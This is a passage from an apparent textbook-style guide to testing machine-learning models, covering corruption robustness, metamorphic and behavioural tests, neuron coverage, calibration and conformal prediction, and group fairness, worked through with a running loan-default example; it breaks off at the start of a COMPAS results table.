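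ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%. On undamaged images its error rate was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, so it made only 55% as many errors there. Much of its advantage disappeared when the images were poor. A second measure, relative corruption error, shows this more clearly by first subtracting each model's error on clean images:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σ [A(s, c) − A_clean]

Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's average error from 43.5% to 80%, and a newer model's from 23.9% to 61%. The newer model has a CE of 61/80, or 76%, but its relative CE is 102%, because its error rose by 37.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern across the networks they compared, where the newer ones did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images.

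The lender could build a similar test by rounding incomes more and more coarsely, or by blanking 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the entries in a field. It should not train the model on the same damage first, because a good score may then reveal little about how the model handles other kinds of damage. In earlier experiments cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich, training on one type of blur did not protect a model against other blurs.

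Artificial damage can also be unrealistic. If self-employed applicants are the ones who leave the income field blank, blanking it at random tests the wrong problem. The mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although a warehouse camera will never be exposed to snow. At high severity the object itself may be hard to make out, and the model is then not the only cause of the error. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which robustness to corrupted images did not carry over to new datasets, and one in which a method that improved performance on a standard image collection consistently reduced it on satellite images. But they also cite a result in which training with artificial blur improved performance on naturally blurry photographs. A corruption test is probably most useful when the team already knows what damage to expect.

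### Metamorphic and behavioural tests

Both retesting and ImageNet-C's error measure require labels. Metamorphic tests do not, because they only check how the output responds to a known change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software, partly on this idea. A tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each:

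- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not count as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. Replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline should leave the verdict the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its score more positive.

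Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic and work on unlabelled text. In late 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative, along with the research models BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the share of cases that each one failed:

| Change or test case | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
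| Two neighbouring letters swapped | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Place name replaced | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Negative phrase added | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

They also tested BERT and RoBERTa on deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Both models were about 91% accurate and outscored people on the benchmark. But when the team paired a question with a reworded copy of itself, such as one with "Can I" changed to "Do you think I can", BERT failed to recognise the match in 69% of cases and RoBERTa in 25%. Both models also seemed to give too much weight to whether the two questions named the same people or places.

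Far more capable language models have since replaced these systems, so the failure rates are out of date. But small changes can still cause errors in research models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the same question-matching task. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the model's answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. Attack software searches for misspellings like the second one, so the example shows that harmful typos exist, not that they are common. The models in this study, which include BERT and Llama-2, are also well behind today's best.

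CheckList also helped people find faults they would otherwise have missed. Eighteen practitioners had two hours each to test BERT on the question task. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs. Those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating test sentences found 6.2. A Microsoft team found many new bugs in its own commercial service in a five-hour session, although the service had already been tested and repaired many times.

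For the loan model, one useful relation concerns debt. Let p(x) be the stated probability of default for application x, and let x⁺ be the same application with monthly debt payments €200 higher. More debt should not make an applicant safer, so the relation is

p(x⁺) ≥ p(x)

The lender takes 10,000 applications, runs the model on each one twice and counts the violations. The model passes on an application if the probability rises from 7% to 9%, and fails if it drops from 7% to 5%. The lender doesn't need to know who repaid. A violation shows that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, but not which one.

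This is only true if the relation itself is true. An applicant with no debts may have no credit history, and a small loan being repaid on time could be a good sign. For such people a lower probability may be right and the "violation" a false alarm, so the lender should restrict the test to applicants who already have debts. Language tests have the same weakness. Swapping two neighbouring letters is usually harmless, but it can turn a question about "casual" relationships into one about "causal" relationships. One of the highest failure rates in CheckList, BERT's 94.6% on simple neutral sentences, arose largely because BERT's training data contained only positive and negative examples.

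A useless model can also pass these tests. For example, a model that gives every applicant a 10% chance of default passes the debt test and every invariance test. The failure rate on constructed sentences is also not an estimate of the failure rate in use. BERT was 91.5% accurate on real film reviews containing negation, yet it failed most of the constructed negation tests. The reviews may have let it succeed without understanding the negation, or the constructed sentences may be unlike what people usually write. A team needs to know which sentences its users will send before it can decide how much the failures matter.

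### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge whether a set of tests is large and varied enough by code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. This measure is almost worthless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems it examined.

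They proposed measuring the network's neurons instead. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines the numbers it receives and passes a result on. For a test set T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons)

If a photograph of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, neuron coverage is 62.5%. In a test of another network, a random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The idea is that a fault may lie in a combination of neurons that ordinary tests never activate.

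DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise coverage and expose errors together. It starts with an input x that several similar networks all place in class c, and repeatedly adjusts x to increase

Σ F_k(x) − λ₁ × F_j(x) + λ₂ × f_n(x)

Here F_j(x) is the probability that one chosen network assigns to class c, the sum adds the probabilities that the other networks assign to c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between finding disagreements and activating new neurons. When the chosen network disagrees with the others, at least one of them must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

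Pei and colleagues searched for inputs on which networks built for the same task disagree. They tested 15 networks and found thousands of such inputs. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when they darkened the image slightly. Retraining on such inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

The search clearly finds errors, but it is doubtful that coverage has much to do with it. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the search more likely succeeds because part of it looks for wrong answers. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link by generating 2,095 test sets with varying coverage. Of 64 comparisons between coverage and the number of errors found, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation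 and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined 210 combinations of model, dataset, coverage measure and test-set size, and also concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of faults.

Ren and colleagues extended the question to language models. They started with 5,000 correctly classified texts and added either altered texts that the model got wrong or similarly altered texts that it still got right. If coverage detects errors, the misclassified texts should raise it more. On one measure, which counts neurons with unusually high or low outputs, the misclassified texts raised coverage in Llama-type models by 22.1 points and the correctly classified ones raised it by 21.6. Across all measures the average difference was 0.32%. Coverage rose mostly because the texts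 were new. It was better at detecting variety, and ranked more diverse test sets higher in 26 of 33 configurations.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that coverage studies have mostly used errors produced by attack algorithms. These studies have seldom tested whether coverage helps to find ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong, or mistakes in the training code, and no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists. This gap affects the evidence on both sides. Coverage might do better on real faults, but nobody has shown that it does.

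Kim and colleagues also found a basic flaw in a prominent newer measure of the spread of neuron outputs. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. The measure's designers tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that reduces the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.4%. On present evidence, a team can use coverage to notice that its tests are too alike, but a high score is not a good reason to release a model.

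### Shifts nobody thought to sample

Tests based on new sources, corruptions and metamorphic relations all depend on someone listing what might change. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that even a test set chosen to match the intended use limits testing to one distribution and draws attention away from rare situations with serious consequences. They recommend that developers write separate test cases for such situations, as software engineers do, rank them by the harm a failure would cause, and involve people who know the setting where the model will be used.

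Suppose the government lets borrowers suspend their payments for six months. People in difficulty temporarily stop defaulting, and a missed payment no longer means what it meant in the training data. Measuring accuracy in the new region, testing with blank income fields and checking the debt relation would not reveal this, because none of them changes the rules of repayment. Someone who has worked in lending might have anticipated it. The lender could then take old records, remove the defaults that a suspension would have postponed, and check which of the model's predictions no longer hold.

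## Calibration: whether stated probabilities can be trusted

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the outcomes occur. Write p(x) for the stated probability of default, and let Y be 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. Perfect calibration means that

P(Y = 1 | p(x) = q) = q for every q between 0 and 1

When a model chooses among many classes, researchers usually check only its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be right.

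As noted earlier, accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off each probability falls. If the lender flags everyone at 50% or more, accuracy stays the same under any change g to the probabilities for which

g(p) ≥ 50% exactly when p ≥ 50%

The loan model's test results contain a fault that accuracy therefore misses:

| | Applicants | Mean forecast | Defaulted | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
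| Flagged | 1,000 | 80% | 600 | 60% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 2% | 400 | 4.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 9.8% | 1,000 | 10% |

The forecasts are too extreme at both ends. If the lender approved the 9,000 unflagged applicants, it would plan for 180 defaults and get 400. With loans of €10,000 each and nothing recovered, it would lose €4 million instead of the planned €1.8 million.

### Measuring calibration

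The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − o_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N the total, f_b the mean forecast in the bin and o_b the observed frequency. With one bin for flagged applicants and one for the rest, the loan model's ECE is

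0.1 × |0.80 − 0.60| + 0.9 × |0.02 − 0.044| = 0.042

With a single bin, the calibration error is |0.098 − 0.100| = 0.002, which looks excellent because forecasts that are too high cancel those that are too low.

Using many narrow bins creates the opposite problem, making the measured calibration error too high. If 100 applicants each have a true 20% risk and the model gives exactly 20%, chance alone will make the observed frequency differ from 20% by about three points on average. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that this upward bias is larger for less accurate models. In one family of image networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models seemed better or worse calibrated.

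ECE also depends on which probability the tester bins. If the loan model's ECE used confidence in the predicted class, the flagged applicants would have a confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 60%, and the others 98% and 95.6%. The model is overconfident for both groups, so the gaps don't cancel, and the ECE is 0.042 even with one bin. A reported ECE means little unless the tester states which probability and which bins they used.

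A useless model can also have a perfect ECE. If the lender gave every applicant a 10% chance of default, the ECE on this test set would be zero. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, penalises such forecasts:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

If an applicant's true risk is r and the model gives q, the expected squared error is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

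This is smallest when q = r. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, because no forecast does better on average than the true probability. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that ECE is not one. They also describe how the Brier score splits into three parts, uncertainty − resolution + reliability. If all forecasts in a bin are equal and o is the overall base rate, then

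Brier score = o(1 − o) − Σ (n_b / N)(o_b − o)² + Σ (n_b / N)(f_b − o_b)²

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Resolution measures how well the model separates risky cases from safe ones, and reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. If every flagged applicant had a forecast of exactly 80% and everyone else exactly 2%, the loan model's score would be

0.090 − 0.028 + 0.005 = 0.067

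Forecasting 10% for every applicant scores 0.090. Correcting the model's two forecasts to 60% and 4.4% would remove the last term and lower its score to 0.062. Most of the model's advantage over the constant forecast therefore comes from separating applicants, and a team that looked only at ECE would miss this.

The Brier score is poor at detecting large relative errors in the predicted probabilities of rare events. If the true risk is 1% and the model predicts 0.1%, a tenth of the true value, the expected score is only 0.00008 higher (worse) than for a correct prediction.

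### Why training produces overconfidence

Most classifiers learn by minimising the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). Raising that probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on a case from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the prediction. A network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can therefore still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Some of its confident predictions on new cases will be wrong, and one that gives the correct answer a probability of only 1% has a loss of 4.6.

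In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) examined a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so choosing the most accurate version would have meant choosing one with worse probabilities. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with a weaker penalty on large parameters, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these features caused the miscalibration.

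The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so minimising it with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model would produce calibrated probabilities. Miscalibration comes from fitting a finite training set too closely.

Well-calibrated probabilities can also become miscalibrated after training if the data distribution shifts, as when the base rate of default doubles. In language models, another cause is training on people's preferences between answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that this training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

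### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues popularised a simple repair that leaves the network unchanged. Before a classifier outputs probabilities it computes a raw score z for each class. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T, so that the probability of class k becomes

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The team chooses T to minimise the log loss on validation data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Changing T doesn't affect which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

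On CIFAR-100, fitting this one number reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, with about 10,000 parameters, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it had only 5,000 validation images to fit them on.

The loan model shows where a single temperature falls short. Changing 80% to 60% requires T = 3.4, while changing 2% to 4.4% requires T = 1.3. Platt scaling, an older method, also allows a constant shift. With z = ln(p / (1 − p)), the correction

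q = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.66z − 0.51))

fits both groups. But it also turns a forecast of 60% into one of 44%, so if any applicants had forecasts near the cut-off, the correction could change who gets flagged. The lender would have to measure accuracy again.

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend toward worse calibration in more accurate models. Guo and colleagues had previously concluded that modern networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated, which suggested such a trend. In the later study, some of the most accurate families, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated, even after temperature scaling had removed simple overconfidence from all the models. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images. Neither size nor the amount of training data explained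 the differences between families, so Minderer and colleagues suspect that the networks' design is responsible.

They also asked when better calibration is worth a loss of accuracy. In their example, a system could decline to answer uncertain cases for a fixed penalty. One model had an error rate 8 points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than about 70% of cases. The answer could be different for a lender that sets interest rates from the probabilities.

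### Calibration under shift

A correction fitted on old data may fail on new data. Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on 80 artificially damaged versions of an image test set, with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. Temperature scaling gave good probabilities on undamaged images, but its ECE rose significantly as the damage grew. They also simulated shift in a dataset of online advertisements by randomly replacing values such as category codes. On the shifted data, the temperature-scaled model had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected model.

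Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best on most datasets. The team used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit, though five still need roughly five times the computing of a single network.

Minderer and colleagues tested newer image models and also saw calibration deteriorate under shift, but so slowly in some recent families that the loss of accuracy probably mattered more. They found that better calibration on ordinary data mostly carried over to shifted data, whereas Ovadia and colleagues had found that it usually did not. The two results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of correcting or training a network, while Minderer and colleagues compared network designs.

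The lender would run into this problem in its new region. Suppose it has corrected the forecast for unflagged applicants from 2% to 4.4%. If the model still flags 60% of defaulters there, 10% of unflagged borrowers default. If its false positive rate has stayed at 4.4%, about 14% default. In both cases, the corrected forecast is less than half the actual default rate.

### Miscalibration hidden in parts of the data

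Even without shift, a model that is well calibrated overall can be miscalibrated on parts of the data, as with the lender's groups A and B. The lender can find that problem because it recorded the groups, but other miscalibrated parts of the data may not match any recorded category.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for such regions automatically. The quantity they estimate is the average error for inputs like x,

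δ(x) = E[Y − p(X) | X = x]

where Y is 1 if the predicted event happens. A negative δ means the probability is too high. A single case says little about δ(x), because Y is only ever 0 or 1, so the method averages the errors of similar cases. It trains a small network to place inputs with similar errors close together, then measures calibration in the regions it finds on separate test data.

They applied the method to 12 language models on four datasets, 48 combinations in all. In 18 of them, the worst region's calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was at least 0.06 higher than the model's overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test cases on average. Temperature scaling improved overall calibration, but it helped less consistently within the regions because it adjusts all cases with the same probability in the same way.

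A search for the worst region will tend to find a bad one even in random data. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the labels in the training and validation data, which destroys any real link between the inputs and the errors, and reran the whole search 20 times for each of six combinations:

| Dataset | Model | Gap found | Average gap with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
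| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real gap was clearly larger every time, so the effect exists. But for Qwen3-8B, the search found a gap almost half as large even where no real gap existed. The researchers also chose these six combinations because they already showed high or moderate variation. They did not run this check on the other 42, so the count of 18 may be too high. All 12 models were base models, without the later training that turns them into assistants.

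In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) guard against false discoveries by using separate samples to form groups and test their calibration. Each group contains cases that are similar in whatever predicts the outcome. Their confidence intervals aim to keep the chance of any false alarm in a set of tests to 5%. They count a group as untested if it has fewer than ten expected events, so rare outcomes require large groups. For example, a group of loan applicants with a 2% forecast would need 500 members.

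They applied this audit to APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. In a low-risk group containing half of the stays with a prediction, predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate. Two chest X-ray classifiers looked well calibrated overall despite having errors in opposite directions. The audit forms its groups without using the model's errors, so it can miss errors tied to a feature unrelated to the outcome. A search based on the errors did better in that case. Even a model calibrated within every group will generally have unequal error rates across groups when their base rates differ.

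### Conformal prediction

Minderer and colleagues list conformal prediction among the alternatives to ECE. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The standard version has three steps:

1. For each of n past cases with a known outcome, compute the score s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to what actually happened).
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores, and take the k-th smallest as the limit, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
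3. For a new case, keep every outcome whose score would be within the limit.

The guarantee is

P(the true outcome is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls within the limit with a probability of at least k / (n + 1).

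Suppose again that the loan model gives every flagged applicant an 80% probability of default and everyone else 2%. With the 10,000 test cases and α = 10%, the limit is 0.2, so each flagged applicant gets the set {default} and everyone else gets {repay}. On the test data, these sets are right for 92% of all applicants, which meets the 90% guarantee, but for only 60% of those flagged. The guarantee covers the average over all applicants, not any particular group.

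With α = 5%, the limit rises to 0.8, and flagged applicants get the set {default, repay}. This set reflects the uncertainty about them, but the lender still has to decide by other means.

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. In the new region, each 90% set would still contain only the model's prediction, so the sets would include the correct answer only 84% of the time.

### How confident is a language model?

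A tester can get a confidence estimate from a language model in at least three ways. The tester can read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared the first two on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

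| Version and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness only, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

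After training for correctness alone, expected calibration error (ECE) fell on HotpotQA and rose elsewhere. The drop on HotpotQA probably reflects more correct answers, not a better ability to tell which answers were correct. Both results are consistent with a model that always states 100% confidence, because its ECE would equal its error rate, which is 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. The stated confidence also failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as a constant would.

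Token probabilities were almost as overconfident. The model writes out its reasoning first, and that text usually determines the answer before the model produces the final tokens, so their probabilities are high whether or not the reasoning was sound. They still helped somewhat to separate correct answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a correct answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for stated confidence.

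The version in the last row earned a reward for its confidence q as well as its answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability r of being correct, the expected reward is r² − (q − r)². The best strategy is to pick the answer most likely to be correct and state its true probability. This nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA at a cost of about one point of accuracy. An ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still large, and results for so small a model may not carry over to today's best.

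Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree requires no access to its internals, but it measures consistency, not correctness. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and gave three different wrong dates, so comparing the answers would have exposed the guessing. But when asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, so at least half of its answers agreed on the same wrong number.

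Kalai and colleagues also explain why a calibrated model can still make things up. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but any date it generates is almost certainly wrong. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in training. Their later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts these one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which a model can learn without such errors.

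A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage that. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability r of being right has an expected score of r, which always beats the zero for abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine score answers this way. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

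r − (1 − r) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if r is greater than t. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the rest. Under ordinary scoring, guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 64. With a target of 90%, each wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing lowers the expected score to −260.

Arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but how much of today's overconfidence it causes is less certain. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. That training involved more than benchmark scores, so the plots cannot isolate the effect of scoring. The experiment by Damani and colleagues is more direct evidence, because they changed only the training reward and calibration changed, but they did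 not change the scoring of a public benchmark.

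## Fairness: errors that fall unequally on groups

Group B makes up a fifth of the loan model's test set but accounts for more than a third of its errors. The model's error rate is 6.4% for group A and 14.4% for group B. In each group, half of the errors are defaulters the model missed and half are people it flagged who repaid.

A gap in error rates between groups doesn't by itself show whether the model is unfair or what caused the gap. The same gap can have several causes, which need different fixes.

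### Where unequal errors come from

One cause of unequal errors is a shortage of examples from some groups. Training reduces the average error, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples has about 5% of the influence on the result. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, notes that skin-disease models trained mostly on light skin do worse on darker skin. More images of darker skin would probably solve only part of the problem, because the dermatologists who label them also do worse on darker skin. Compression, privacy protection and adversarial training can also widen these gaps.

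Extra examples are little use if a feature is less informative for some people. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, miss low oxygen levels three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, according to the same guide. A model that relies on the reading has worse information about Black patients, however many of them are in its training data. Similarly, bank records may give the lender little information about people who are paid in cash. A team can test for this by adding examples from the badly served group and retraining. If the gap stops shrinking while it is still large, the features or the labels are a more likely cause than a shortage of examples.

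Labels that record past decisions can carry the bias in those decisions. Suppose the lender trained a model to predict which applications its loan officers had approved. If the officers had been harsher on group B, a model that copied them perfectly would be 100% accurate but would treat group B just as harshly. Using arrest records as the label for reoffending creates a similar problem, because arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

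A proxy target is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs as a proxy for those needs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059.

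But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because Black patients received less of it. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients therefore averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the disparity.

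The team then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to a model in advance, so 46.5% is a benchmark rather than a realistic target. The team also trained new models on the hospital's data. The top-scoring group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. All the models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so comparing their accuracy would have given little warning of this difference.

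*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool meant to detect this kind of distortion automatically. The tool compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels, and could identify the least biased one using data from only 1,024 patients, half of them Black.

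Finally, a single threshold can produce unequal error rates even when the data, features and labels are sound. In the loan test, 8% of group A and 18% of group B defaulted. If the model's probabilities are right, more people in group B have records that look risky, including some who repay. The same threshold will then usually flag a larger share of group B's good borrowers.

### Competing definitions

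A fairness metric compares a model's decisions or errors across groups, or its treatment of similar individuals. Whether the loan model counts as fair depends on which of four common definitions of group fairness is used. For calibration, the table treats "flagged" and "not flagged" as the model's only two forecasts.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
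|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants flagged | 8% | 18% | No |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | 60% and 3.5% | 60% and 8.8% | No |
| Precision parity | Share of flagged applicants who default | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Calibration within groups | Default rate at each forecast, which must also match the forecast | 60% if flagged, 3.5% if not | 60% if flagged, 8.8% if not | No |

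Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that requires only equal true positive rates. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, defines "positive" here as the favourable outcome. The loan model treats default as positive, and it passes when the test does the same, because it catches 60% of defaulters in both groups. But the favourable outcome for an applicant is approval. The model fails when approval counts as positive, because it would approve 96.5% of the people who repay in group A and 91.2% in group B. A tester who uses a fairness library should check which outcome the library counts as positive.

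Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar results. If d(i, j) measures how different two applicants are and D(i, j) how different their predicted outcomes are, then

D(i, j) ≤ d(i, j) for every pair of applicants

The difficulty is in choosing d. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a gap in employment makes two applicants different.

A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction would stay the same had the person belonged to another group. To test this, a tester must change the person's group and whatever group membership would have affected. If women in the lender's region earn less because employers pay them less, changing an applicant's sex means changing her income too. Chen and colleagues use the name "causal fairness" for a simpler test that changes only the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect the decision.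 The simpler test requires no theory of what causes what, but it misses discrimination that works through other features.

### Why the definitions conflict

The loan model has equal precision and equal true positive rates, yet unequal false positive rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that explains this. Take a group of N people with base rate p, true positive rate TPR and precision PPV. The model correctly flags N × p × TPR defaulters. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the N × (1 − p) people who repay gives

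false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For the two groups, this is

A: (0.08 / 0.92) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 3.5%

B: (0.18 / 0.82) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 8.8%

Only the first factor differs between the groups. To lower group B's false positive rate to 3.5%, the lender would have to change one of the others. If the true positive rate stayed at 60%, precision would have to rise to 79%, which would require a better model. If precision stayed at 60%, the true positive rate would have to fall to 24%, and the lender would miss about 274 of the group's 360 defaulters instead of 144.

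Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about probabilities, which doesn't depend on any cut-off. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, an equal average forecast for the positives in each group, and an equal average forecast for the negatives in each group. Call the average forecast u for defaulters and v for people who repay. Calibration means that the forecasts in each group average out to its base rate, so

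p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, or (1 − p) × v = p × (1 − u)

If u and v are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only if v = 0 and u = 1, which means the model predicts every outcome perfectly. The other exception is when the groups have equal base rates. Giving everyone the base rate as a forecast then satisfies all three conditions, although the lender cannot use it to distinguish between individuals.

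Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if it is close to one of these exceptions. More accurate prediction therefore reduces the conflict between the conditions. If the loan model had a true positive rate and precision of 95% in both groups, its false positive rates would be 0.4% and 1.1%.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with criminal records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) gives results for 7,214 defendants and counts every score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending:

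| | Black defendants | White defendants |
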